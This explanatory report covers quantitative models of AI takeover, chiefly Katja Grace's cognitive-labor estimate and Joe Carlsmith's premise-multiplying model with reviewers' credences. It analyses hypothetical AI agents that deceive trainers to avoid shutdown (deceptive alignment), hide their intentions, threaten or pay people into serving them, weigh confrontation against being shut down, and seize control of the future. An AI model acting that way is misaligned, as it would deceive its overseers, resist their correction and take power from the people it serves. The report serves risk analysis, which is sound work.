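# Quantitative models of whether misaligned AI agents would take control of the future

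## What is being estimated, and why is the informal argument not enough?

Quantitative models of AI takeover are attempts to calculate, from stated inputs, how likely it is that AI systems with goals of their own will end up deciding what happens to the world in the long run. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about this for years, mostly in words. The models are meant to replace the last step of the verbal argument with a calculation.

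In its shortest form the verbal argument has four lines:

1. There will be AI agents, meaning systems that pursue goals.
2. They will be highly capable, better than people at most things that matter.
3. Their goals will be bad, in that people would reject the world those goals lead to.
4. So the future will be bad.

Lines 1 to 3 are predictions about what people will build. Several reasons for them appear in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a wiki page from a research group that studies where AI is heading ("x-risk" means existential risk, the risk of extinction or something comparably bad and permanent). Businesses will pay for a system that can achieve an objective on its own, so there will probably be agents. Nobody has a description of human goals precise enough to give to a machine, or a known procedure for giving a machine any particular goal,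 so the goals may well be wrong. For capability, MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from no knowledge of the board game Go to playing better than any human in three days of training.

Even if all three predictions come true, the last line does not follow. Katja Grace rejected the inference in *Will AI end everything?*, a 2023 talk built around nearly the same four lines. She argued that there could be some amount of smart AI with bad goals, and the whole world together might still win against it.

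Lines 1 to 3 are true in two very different worlds. In the first, one AI agent, somewhat cleverer than any scientist alive, wants something horrible and faces eight billion people, their governments and armies, and all the software that still does what they ask. In the second, there are ten billion such agents, each a hundred times as fast as a person, all working to one plan. It would be odd to feel sure that the agent wins in the first world or that the people win in the second. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) made the same point with a wider range of capabilities. If all the AI systems together are slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann, they probably cannot take over the world, and if they are as capable as a million modern civilizations, they probably can.

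AI Impacts concludes on its wiki that whether the argument holds is "a quantitative question, not an analytical one". It depends on how much badly motivated AI there is, how far its goals differ from human ones, how much smarter it is than everyone else and how easily it can cause destruction. Short versions of the argument tend to hide this. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a later summary by AI Impacts, says the AI systems will be highly competent "and so gain the power to achieve their goals", but whether competence would give them that power is the point in dispute.

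Grace also applied the argument to corporations instead of AI systems. Corporations pursue goals, can do things no individual could, and seek maximum revenue, which is not what humanity wants most. They cause real trouble, but few people expect them to end human control of the world. This may well be because they consist of people, who restrain them, or because they are not clever or coherent enough to be that dangerous. But these are matters of degree, so anyone who relies on these explanations has to say how clever, how coherent and how free of human restraint AI systems will be.

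Some people think the last line holds anyway. MIRI argues that superhuman AI would be too far ahead for the details to matter. As a lower bound, it compares such AI to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would do about two hundred years of thinking in a week, and MIRI expects them to beat the rest of the world as a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one. MIRI grants that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because experiments take time however fast one thinks, but it still expects an enormous lead.

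The conclusion is persuasive if that picture is accurate, but the picture includes specific values for the nation's population and speed, and an unstated assumption that the whole nation is on one side. None of these follows from the premises that agents will exist, be highly capable and have bad goals. If the ten thousand were two, or if half the nation sided with humanity, the conclusion would need a new argument.

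### What the words mean

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to bring about goals. AI Impacts words the definition to cover people, who are often inconsistent but still bring about certain outcomes overall. Agency is a matter of degree. Grace puts a thermostat near the low end, a thermostat that also controls the windows further along, and, near the high end, a system that would build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees.

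She suspects that buyers will mostly want systems well short of the far end of the range, since employers tend to prefer staff who keep to their role over staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. MIRI expects the opposite because it thinks solving long problems in a world full of surprises is nearly the same as pursuing a goal stubbornly, so buyers who want capable systems will be asking for agents. Anyone who counts AI agents has to pick a cut-off along that range, and the choice can change the count a great deal.

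Misalignment also comes in degrees, and the everyday use of the word includes systems that would not take control of the future. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) compares several published definitions. Some concern an agent's goals and others its behavior, but all involve something unintended or undesirable from a human point of view. He notes that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned by that standard.

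The argument needs a much stronger condition. One candidate Thorstad proposes is that the agent values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh, for the agent, the harm of disempowering humanity. Here, an agent is misaligned if pursuing its goals would lead to a future that humans would reject. This definition allows for some error in the agent's goals. As Grace points out, people already differ in what they value, and an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse a ruler, on average, than a stranger. The definition also excludes many agents with short horizons. For example, a player who cares only about winning the current game of timed chess has no reason to use up the clock amassing resources. People who expect nearly all AI agents to be misaligned often disagree with those who expect few about how wide the range of acceptable goals is and whether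 training produces goals within it.

Calling an AI agent *competent* means little unless we specify its opponent. The proper opponent is the *human side*, which means humans together with the AI systems and other tools that still serve them, rather than an unaided person. Grace gives art as an example. An AI agent that makes pictures would easily outpace an artist working in 2015. By the end of 2022 people had AI image generators, and with those they might have been nearly as quick as the agent.

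An agent that outperforms any single scientist may still be weak compared with a society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann among them. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also make an agent more powerful, and an AI system may start with none of them. But Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing what humanity already knows and at coordinating with one another.

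*Control of the future* means deciding what happens in the long run, which is different from survival. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes one especially bad form of AI takeover as a loss of humanity's control over its future, and that can happen while everyone is alive and even comfortable. An engineered virus could also kill everyone without leaving any AI in charge. MIRI expects extinction and loss of control to happen together, because a superhuman AI would want the matter and energy that people live on and would remove possible rivals. That claim needs its own evidence, and a probability of extinction cannot substitute for a probability of lost control.

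In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales distinguishes AI gaining power from humans losing it, and asks what has to be true for one to cause the other. Loss of control also need not be a disaster by definition. In *Scenario*, its description of a future controlled by malign AI agents, AI Impacts says that losing control is not necessarily bad, only a very bad sign. The harm depends on what whoever gains control wants, so the models have to include misalignment separately from loss of control.

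### The four quantities

With the terms fixed, the missing step comes down mainly to four numbers.

The first quantity is the *number of agents*, which depends on what counts as one agent. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) counts active AI systems rather than machines or running processes, and treats a controller and its subagents as one unit when they act as one system. The *misaligned share* is the fraction of agents with goals of the kind just described. *Relative capability* is how effective one misaligned agent is compared with one unit of the human side, such as one person with their usual tools. *Coordination* is the extent to which the misaligned agents act together, and the extent to which the humans do.

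An example with invented figures shows how the four quantities fit together. Suppose there are a million AI agents, 100,000 of them (a tenth) are misaligned, and each can do the work of 50 people with their tools. If the misaligned agents all work together, humans face the equivalent of 5 million people. If the same agents divide evenly among a thousand incompatible goals, each faction is equivalent to only 5,000 people, and the factions may obstruct one another as much as they obstruct humans. Multiplying the number of agents by 50 is itself an assumption, since fifty ordinary people may not add up to one very good strategist, and a hundred thousand copies of one strategist may mostly have the same ideas.

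The quantities also depend on one another. If every agent is a copy of the same model, the copies will probably share its goals, so the misaligned share is likely to be close to zero or one. Many developers using different kinds of training could more easily produce a mixture of aligned and misaligned agents.

### Two ideas from probability

A *conditional probability* is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Picture 100 equally likely futures. In 40 of them developers deploy misaligned agents, and in 10 of those 40 the agents take control. The chance of a takeover given that misaligned agents exist is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The chance of both is 10 out of 100, which is also what multiplication gives:

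P(deployed and takeover) = P(deployed) × P(takeover given deployed) = 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

The condition "given deployed" is easy to overlook. Someone asked how likely the agents are to win might answer 10% because they have already accounted for the 60 futures that contain no such agents. Multiplying that by 40% gives 4%, which counts the doubt about deployment twice.

The other idea is the difference between a *share within one world* and a *probability across possible worlds*. Suppose that Ann and Ben both expect 30% of the world's thinking to serve misaligned goals, and that whichever side has more than half of the thinking wins. Ann thinks the share will be 30% in every possible future, so she gives humans no chance of losing. Ben expects one AI model to do almost all the thinking and gives it a 30% chance of being misaligned. In his view the share will be either nearly 100% or nearly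 zero, and humans have a 30% chance of losing. Estimating that chance therefore requires knowing how the share varies across possible worlds, which a model that reports only the average does not show.

### The kinds of model

No single model handles all of this. Some start with the amount of useful thinking in the world, called *cognitive labor*, and treat it as a resource that can go toward different goals. Others, like Joe Carlsmith's, assign a probability to each premise of the argument. Several model one part of the problem and fix the rest by assumption. For instance, in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), an AI weighs the risk that humans will shut it down against what it could lose by confronting them. The model assumes that every confrontation succeeds, so it can help explain when an AI would try to take control, but not whether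 the attempt would work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route that involves no such attempt, in which means of control such as voting and consumer choice weaken as AI gradually replaces human labor and thinking.

| Kind of model | Question | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting of cognitive labor | Would more of the world's thinking serve bad futures than good ones? | Amount of AI thinking, the part that agents control, the share of bad goals |
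| Premise-multiplying model | How likely is catastrophe if every step of the argument has to hold? | One conditional probability for each step |
| Population model | When could a group of AI agents grow without permission? | Agents gained and lost, and how much they help one another |
| Contest function | How does an advantage in strength become a chance of winning? | Numbers and capability on both sides |
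| Model of divided sides | How much does it matter if the AIs, or the humans, do not act together? | Number of factions and how far their goals conflict |
| Decision model | When would a misaligned AI choose to fight? | Risk of shutdown, cost of conflict, value of winning |
| Model of gradual loss | Could humans lose control with no fight at all? | How much work and decision-making passes to AI |

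## How much of the world's thinking would serve bad futures?

In her 2023 talk, Grace replaced the doubtful last step of the argument with a comparison between the amount of thinking that works toward futures people would reject and the amount that works toward futures they would want. If there is more of the first, she considers that a reason to expect a bad future, but not proof of one.

She uses "thinking" broadly, to include both writing an email and the processing that adjusts your foot to the floor as you walk. By this measure, eight billion people do about eight billion years of thinking every year. The useful part of this is cognitive labor, which people use up like gasoline. A person has a year of thinking to use over the next year, and it will bring only some goals closer.

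### How much new thinking there will be

Grace's short essay *AI* (2026) compares the arrival of AI to the move from gathering wild plants to farming. Until recently, almost all useful thinking came from human brains, which are slow to multiply, and each person had one brain's worth. People sell much of their thinking to employers, and the head of a large company may indirectly control a million times as much as one person has. But people keep some of it, and they use it to follow politics, negotiate and look after their own interests. AI thinking won't necessarily be spread among people in this way.

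The 2023 model has no figure for the amount of new thinking. Grace expects AI eventually to do so much more thinking than humans that she leaves human thinking out of the total, so her percentages are shares of AI thinking. This works only for a fairly late stage of AI development. A 14% share of AI thinking would be about 13% of all thinking if AI did nine tenths of the world's thinking, but only 7% if AI did half.

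### How much of it AI agents would control

Grace makes three guesses: how likely an AI system is to be an agent, how much of its thinking an agent can devote to its own goals, and how much of the thinking done by other AI systems the agents will get to use. Those other systems are tools, like a calculator or Google Maps, which are useful to whoever operates them and have no goals of their own.

**Systems that are agents (28%).** The reason to expect agents that Grace finds most convincing is that customers will pay for a system that can get things done without them.

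Developers might also create agents by accident. To train a neural network to recognize cats, they start with a random one, show it a picture, adjust its internal numbers so that its answer is slightly closer to the right one, and repeat until it works. The resulting software does the job, but the developers do not know how. If agents are good at such jobs, some of this software may be an agent or contain one. AI that learns by copying humans may also pick up their habit of pursuing goals. Grace's example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had been threatening people.

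In the longer run, agents might crowd out tools, because a system that pursues its goals consistently does not waste effort undoing its own work. This is related to the *coherence arguments*, which, according to AI Impacts' *Will advanced AI be agentic?*, might imply that a system that already pursues goals to some degree will do so more strongly over time.

She found most of these reasons ambiguous, and even the commercial one favors agents that keep to their role. Her example in the talk was a wedding planner, who should help with the flowers and the music but not start repairing your family relationships to make the seating plan easier. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* makes a similar point about horses. A horse is a weak sort of agent, and it is plausibly worth much more than one that zealously optimized for something.

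A reader who commented on the talk thought the wedding example was misleading. We want wedding planners to keep out of family matters because most of them would handle those matters badly. If you knew your planner was also excellent with families and finances, you might ask them to improve your life as a whole. If so, people's preference for agents with narrow roles should weaken as AI systems become more capable.

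This is a good objection, but clients also care about motives. You would not give a brilliant planner access to your bank account if you had no idea what the planner wanted. In her 2022 essay, Grace calls this uncertainty a serious disadvantage for AI agents looking for work. Even an agent with good goals is a risk to its employer if nobody can check those goals, so where trust matters, the job may go to people with tools.

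By 2026 Grace sounded surer about the commercial pressure, though she did not give a new percentage. She wrote that people were scrambling to turn AI into agents, and that an agent is worth far more than a bundle of tools a person has to operate.

The 28% is a guess about the share of *systems* that are agents, but the model uses it as the share of *thinking* that agents do. If the average agent did five times as much thinking as the average tool, that 28% of systems would do 66% of the thinking.

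Grace estimates that an agent with a harmful long-term plan could spend 50% of its thinking on its own goals. It also has to do the job it was made for, and if it works on its plan instead of looking things up for its users, they may switch to a competitor. Grace thinks the share could be very low where competition is fierce and fairly high where there is none, so she chose a value in the middle.

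An agent's effort cannot always be divided this way. Grace's 2022 essay gives the example of an AI that writes advertisements. If it can write copy that satisfies the client and also slightly advances its own aims, the same hour of work serves both.

Either humans or AI agents could end up directing the thinking that tools do. Grace guessed that AI agents would capture 20% of it across the whole range of scenarios, and gave no reasons.

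### How many of the goals are bad

An AI agent's goal can be bad in two ways. The agent might want a long-run future that people would hate, or it might want something harmless in itself that requires all the resources, leaving none for people to use for anything else. Grace guessed that half of AI agents' goals would be bad in one of these ways. She considered three questions.

The first question is whether good goals are hard to find. They may be, because even harmless goals conflict when resources are limited. Suppose Alice and Bob are planning a party. Alice wants as many cupcakes as possible and Bob wants really good music. The party could easily have both, but if they have only $200, Alice would like to spend it all on cupcakes and Bob would like to spend it all on a band. Likewise, an AI with nearly any open-ended goal could use whatever humans have. But many goals are not open-ended.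 Grace wanted a green card and did not try to take over the world to get one. She thinks a smarter version of herself would have found a quicker way to get the card, still without trying to take over the world. However, agents with long-term goals have a reason to accumulate resources, so they may be the ones still around in fifty years.

Another argument for pessimism is that an AI is unlikely to end up with our values because so many others are possible. Grace thinks this is a bad argument, since people manage to make cars even though there are a great many ways to arrange metal.

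A better argument is that human value is fragile, meaning that a small error in describing it could ruin the result. In a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, someone writes down human values but forgets about boredom, and gets a world that is good in many ways but unbearably dull. Grace replied that machine learning usually doesn't make this kind of mistake. AI-generated faces have noses and look much more like faces than anything she could draw, and an AI might similarly learn her values better than she could write them down. One answer is that the AI was producing a typical face, and asking for the most face-like face possible gives something horrifying, which matters if agents push their goals to extremes.

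Her second question is whether people will be tempted to build AI with bad goals. She was more confident about this one. A company can profit immediately from an AI whose long-term effects are unknown, and if those effects turn out to be bad, most of the harm will fall on other people. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to increase one company's revenue. It might be very valuable to the company for a while, and then keep gathering money and power, constrained only by laws that are still too expensive to break. Developers can also be wrong about the danger, as many people must be, given how much they disagree about it.

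The third question is whether developers could give an AI the goal they chose. Training covers a limited number of situations, and many different goals would produce the same behavior in all of them. So the system may behave quite differently in a new one.

A worse possibility is *deceptive alignment*. An agent might identify cats correctly because it wants to keep running and understands that people will keep running it if it does the task well, rather than because it values identifying cats. Its other values could be anything, and further training would not correct them, since it already behaves as its trainers want. Grace said this argument seemed important but that she did not understand it very well. She also thought researchers might learn enough about the insides of AI systems to detect such deception.

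Choosing the goals of one AI system would not settle the goals of the others. AI Impacts points out that different developers can build agents with different goals, and that the agents that spread will be the cheap and profitable ones, which may well not be the safe ones.

Bad goals look easy to find, but it is unclear how hard good ones are to find or to instill. One half is a reasonable summary of that uncertainty, but it isn't based on any count.

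### Putting the numbers together

Grace reported a total of 14% and did not show the multiplication. The following formula is a reconstruction from the values she gave:

Share serving bad goals = (agents' share × part they keep + tools' share × part agents capture) × share of goals that are bad

= (0.28 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.2) × 0.5

= (0.140 + 0.144) × 0.5 = 0.142

Out of every 100 hours of AI thinking, agents do 28 and spend 14 of those on their own goals. Tools do the other 72, and agents capture about 14 of those. Together, those two sets of 14 hours put about 28 hours under the agents' direction, and half of that time, 14 hours, serves bad goals.

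Another formula also fits. If Grace's 28% was already the share of thinking that agents *control*, multiplying it by one half gives 14% directly. The two readings agree because, with these inputs, agents capture about as much thinking from tools as they give up to their users.

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at Grace's values.

| Input | Grace's value | Result if the input halves | Result if it doubles | Result as it goes from 0% to 100% |
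|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that are agents | 28% | 12.1% | 18.4% | 10.0% to 25.0% |
| Thinking agents keep for their own goals | 50% | 10.7% | 21.2% | 7.2% to 21.2% |
| Tool thinking that agents capture | 20% | 10.6% | 21.4% | 7.0% to 43.0% |
| Goals that are bad | 50% | 7.1% | 28.4% | 0% to 28.4% |

Halving or doubling the share of bad goals changes the result more than doing the same to any other input, because that share multiplies everything else. But if each input could be anything from 0% to 100%, the share of tool thinking that agents capture would matter most, because tools do 72% of the thinking in this model. This is also the one input for which Grace gave no reasons, so anyone who wanted to improve the model could start there.

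The share of AI systems that are agents has a limited effect on the result. With Grace's other values unchanged, AI agents direct half of the thinking done by agents and a fifth of the thinking done by tools, so turning a tool into an agent moves only 30% of its thinking from human to AI direction. Even if every AI system were an agent, the result would be 25%.

The calculations above change one input at a time, but in reality the inputs may change together. For instance, agents whose goals conflict with ours have more reason to seize tools. As an extreme example, suppose that in half of all possible worlds every goal is bad and agents capture 35% of tool thinking, while in the other half no goal is bad and they capture 5%. The average inputs are still 50% and 20%, as in Grace's model, but the average share of thinking that serves bad goals rises from 14.2% to 19.6%. Multiplying the average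 inputs misses this increase because it treats the inputs as independent.

### Why 14% of the thinking is not a 14% chance of doom

The 14% is an average over everything that might happen. In a world that matched the average, a seventh of AI thinking would serve bad goals, which might not be a great threat. As with Ann and Ben, the chance of losing depends on how much the share varies between possible worlds.

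In this invented example, four possible worlds are equally likely, and 25% of the thinking in each serves good futures. The rest serves either bad futures or nothing in particular. The table gives the share that serves bad futures under three assumptions about how much the worlds differ.

| Invented world | Worlds all alike | One very bad world | Two fairly bad worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14% | 2% | 1% |
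| B | 14% | 4% | 1% |
| C | 14% | 10% | 27% |
| D | 14% | 40% | 27% |
| Average | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Chance that bad exceeds good | 0% | 25% | 50% |

The average share of thinking that serves bad futures is the same in every column, but the chance that bad futures get more thinking than good ones ranges from zero to one half. The share that serves good futures matters just as much. If it were 10% instead of 25%, bad futures would get more thinking than good ones in every world of the "all alike" column.

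Since an average of 14% of the thinking serves bad goals, more than half of it could serve them in at most 28% of worlds. Any more such worlds would by themselves bring the average above 14%. But even where less than half of the thinking serves bad goals, that could still be more than serves good futures, since a lot of thinking serves neither.

After making the slides for her talk, Grace built a fuller model in which the inputs could vary. It included a guess at how much thinking goes toward good futures, which the 14% figure leaves out. In this model, more thinking went to bad futures than to good ones in 27% of worlds. She gave this result in the talk but not the input distributions, so listeners could not check which of them mattered most.

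### From 27% to 18%

Grace then gave two reasons why a world might not be doomed even if more of its thinking serves bad futures than good ones.

Bad goals differ from each other. If the people who want a good future mostly want the same kind of future, and the misaligned agents want many different things, the agents will get in each other's way. In the invented world with a 40% bad share, four equal groups of agents with incompatible goals would each have 10%, while the good side would have 25%. Models of divided sides examine whether the groups would stay apart and whether people would stick together.

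The other reason is that power depends on owning things as well as on thinking. If AI systems cannot own property or earn wages, the money for their work goes to the humans who own them. It is then less clear that clever AI systems would gain power over time, at least in an economy where people get things by paying for them.

These two considerations brought her estimate down from 27% to about 18%, and she did not say how much each contributed. If misaligned agents could win only in the worlds where bad futures get more of the thinking, an 18% total would mean that they win in two thirds of those worlds. But they might sometimes win with less of the thinking, for instance because they are better organized or because destroying things is easier than protecting them. If they won in 5% of the other worlds, the same total would mean that they win in about 53% of the worlds where they are ahead.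 Both of her adjustments lower the estimate, and she made no upward adjustment for the possibility of winning with less of the thinking.

The 18% estimate is for one scenario, in which AI agents with bad goals come to control the future. AI Impacts includes versions ranging from an immediate plan to destroy humanity to a gradual accumulation of social and economic power. Grace's estimate for doom by any route was 19%. If the two estimates are consistent, all the other ways AI could end the world or take the future from humans add only about one percentage point.

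She did not want anyone to rely on these figures. She told her audience that she had made up the inputs, had settled on 19% that morning and might change it the next day. She hoped people would see how one might arrive at such a guess, notice its flaws and make a better one.

### Is an hour of thinking always worth the same?

The model adds up all thinking as if it were equally useful for shaping the future. This cannot be quite right, because the definition includes the thinking people use to keep their balance, and an hour spent planning a coup does more to decide the future than an hour spent walking.

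The value of thinking also depends on the knowledge and resources the thinker can use. In her 2022 essay, Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an ordinary person in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks brought from across the ocean because he benefits from what millions of other people have worked out and built. AI systems can probably get much of that knowledge by reading, but they may lack the legal rights and connections to use it as Bob does.

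Better thinking would also barely improve the results of some tasks. Nobody can beat a competent player at tic-tac-toe, and even a genius couldn't design a fork twice as good as the ones we have. In a contest, extra thinking on one side may only cancel extra thinking on the other, as when a brilliant AI prosecutor faces a brilliant AI defense lawyer. Grace guesses that performance could go far above the human level overall, but she considers the question open, and the answer probably differs between areas such as weapons design and persuasion.

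Humans with AI tools may be nearly as good as AI agents at some of the important tasks. An agent's main practical advantage is that its abilities are all in one mind, so it does not have to stop to operate a separate tool. Similarly, being able to do sums in your head helps when you have to make hundreds of quick decisions, but matters little when you are buying a house and have time to use a calculator. In a long scientific project, an hour of an agent's thinking might therefore be worth about the same as an hour of human-directed AI thinking, but in a crisis that changes by the minute, it might be worth considerably more.

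A modest difference in how much each side's thinking is worth would change the result. In the invented example where all worlds are alike, 14% of the thinking serves bad futures and 25% serves good ones. If an hour of the misaligned agents' thinking were worth 1.8 hours of the other side's, the agents would be slightly ahead.

### Does the side with more thinking win?

Even if every hour of thinking is equally valuable, using the model requires some reason to believe that more thinking brings more power. AI Impacts says it knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence should always outweigh disadvantages in other resources. Grace's 2022 essay offers some evidence that it does not. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but far from domination. Elected politicians are only somewhat smarter than the people who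 elect them, and elephants do not rule gnats despite being smarter.

This evidence shows that a modest advantage in intelligence is often outweighed by other factors, but it is weaker evidence about very large advantages. The gap between an IQ of 100 and an IQ of 130 is tiny compared with the gap that MIRI expects between humanity and superhuman AI. Elephants and gnats are also not competing for control. Finally, the examples compare individuals, whereas the cognitive labor model compares totals. A million average people do far more thinking in total than one genius, and they can usually get their way.

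It is still hard to believe that a side would win with 51% of the relevant thinking but lose with 49%, as happens in the simple version of the model. The chance of winning would probably rise more smoothly with a side's share of the thinking, and Grace's later adjustments allow for this only roughly.

The model compares the two amounts of thinking at one moment, but the agents who are behind then may be ahead ten years later. Several people raised a version of this concern with Grace, asking whether a world with a few misaligned and fairly agentic AI systems that are not yet strong enough to take over is safe, or will just go wrong later. She thought the concern was reasonable, but she did not want to call something an existential risk merely because nobody could explain how humans would be all right forever, since hardly any situation would pass that test. She preferred to count the cases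 in which people seem likely to die or lose everything soon. Her percentages therefore leave out some of the slower dangers, and a reader who cares about the very long run might want a higher number.

### How much thinking serves good futures?

Most of the thinking people do probably has no particular effect on the long-run future. Grace said it was hard to guess what fraction serves good futures. She made up a number for her fuller model, and its size matters a lot.

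With her average inputs, agents direct about 28 of every 100 hours of AI thinking and people direct about 72. Half of the agents' hours, 14, serve bad goals. If the agents with acceptable goals have no effect on the future either way, people need to spend about 14 of their 72 hours, or a fifth, on good futures to match the hours that serve bad ones. If they spend only a tenth, more thinking serves bad futures than good ones, even with these average inputs.

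But the agents with acceptable goals may work as hard for good futures as the other agents work for bad ones. In that case, their 14 hours already match the 14 bad hours, and anything people add puts the good side ahead. Whether they work that hard depends on what "not bad" means, because an AI that only wants to win at chess may be harmless but would do little to bring about a good future.

The model also counts all of a badly motivated agent's free time as spent on a bad future, but only a fraction of human time as spent on a good one. An agent may have to spend much of its free time on repairs, on hiding its intentions or on small projects that come to nothing. If half of it went this way, the bad share would drop from 14% to 7%. People who give no thought to the long-run future might also resist a takeover if they noticed one, and their thinking would then serve the human side. Both corrections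 favor humans, provided that people notice in time.

Grace had other doubts about the argument. Its main concepts are vague, and she suspected that most of the arguments in circulation came from people who wanted to explain why AI is dangerous, though she thought she was biased in the other direction. People could also change some of the inputs. For example, better research into what happens inside AI systems could lower the share of bad goals. She also thought the model probably involved what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, an error that comes from multiplying many steps together, but she guessed that it did little harm here.

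## What chance results from multiplying the steps of the argument?

Grace's model estimates how much thinking serves bad futures, and someone then has to turn that amount into a chance of losing. A premise-multiplying model estimates that chance directly. Its author lists the steps that lead to catastrophe, gives each one a probability conditional on the earlier steps, and multiplies the probabilities. Carlsmith built the best-known model of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization.

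### Carlsmith's six premises

The model is about AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand the world well enough to see how power over people would help with those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

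The table shows how likely he thought each premise was, assuming all the premises above it are true. The short names are this report's own.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
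| Damage | Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | Losing power like this destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't quite fit the premises.

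He found alignment difficulty especially hard to judge. Making a system that wouldn't seek power in any circumstances looked very difficult to him. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and he thought training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot. On the other hand, developers might release a dangerous system because it had pretended to be safe, or because they feared falling behind a less careful competitor. He was more pessimistic about the damage premise. He expected smaller accidents to give people some warning, but he doubted that every developer would heed it.

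In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He doesn't seem to have published new credences for the premises, as Bates pointed out in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a later essay about uncertainty in this model. Readers therefore cannot tell which ones he changed. Raising the original credences by at most ten points each would be enough, since 75%, 85%, 50%, 70%, 50% and 95% multiply to 10.6%.

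Carlsmith's probability for the feasibility premise may look too low today. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists forecasts that AI able to do all economically valuable work will arrive between 2027 and 2047. This is not quite the same milestone as an APS system, but all the dates are well before 2070. If feasibility were certain, Carlsmith's other original estimates would multiply to 7.9%.

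### The contest is inside one number

A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The informal argument skips the step from damage on that scale to the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone. In this model, that step is a single probability, 40%, which has to account for the number of misaligned systems, their capability, their willingness to work together and the strength of the human side.

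Carlsmith discusses at length how misaligned systems might pay, persuade or threaten people into working for them, and how copies of one system might coordinate much better than human groups do. He also discusses how humans might respond to the first serious failures with recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans. But he does not calculate the 40% from any of this. He writes that the AI systems' success is far from certain, but that things look dire once the damage has reached that scale.

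The earlier premises don't specify how much help humans would get from aligned AI. Alignment could be hard enough that a careless developer releases a misaligned system while more careful developers have equally capable aligned ones. Participants in a workshop on the model raised this problem, and Ben Levinstein, one of the report's reviewers, asked for more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI.

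An invented example shows how much the result could depend on whether the human side has aligned APS systems. Suppose it has them in half of the futures with great damage and loses only 15% of the time in those futures. In the other half it has none and loses 65% of the time. The average is 40%, as in the model. If we then learned that the human side would have aligned systems in 90% of these futures, we should lower the 40% to 20%, and the chance of catastrophe would drop from 5.1% to 2.6%.

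### What the reviewers changed

Twelve reviewers, two of them anonymous, gave their own probabilities for the argument's premises. Nate Soares of MIRI used a shorter, three-premise version from the report's appendix, where Carlsmith gave 65% to feasibility, 35% to alignment difficulty and 20% to everything after that, which again multiplies to about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiplies to 77%, and said that even this seemed a bit low.

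All figures in the next table are percentages. A reviewer's overall estimate did not have to equal the product of the six credences.

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | 85 | – | 95 | 95 for the last three together | – | – | over 77 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
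| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
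| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The premises about alignment difficulty and disempowerment account for most of the disagreement. Daniel Kokotajlo's six credences multiply to 44% and Ben Garfinkel's to 0.4%, a ratio of about 108. Alignment difficulty contributes a factor of 5 to that ratio, disempowerment 3.2, feasibility 2.6, and the other three premises together 2.6.

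The same two premises explain the most extreme estimate in the table. David Thorstad gave 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment, which alone makes his result 32,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. These premises don't explain every estimate, however. David Wallace's is low mainly because he doubted that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, and the first anonymous reviewer expected warnings and corrections to prevent serious damage.

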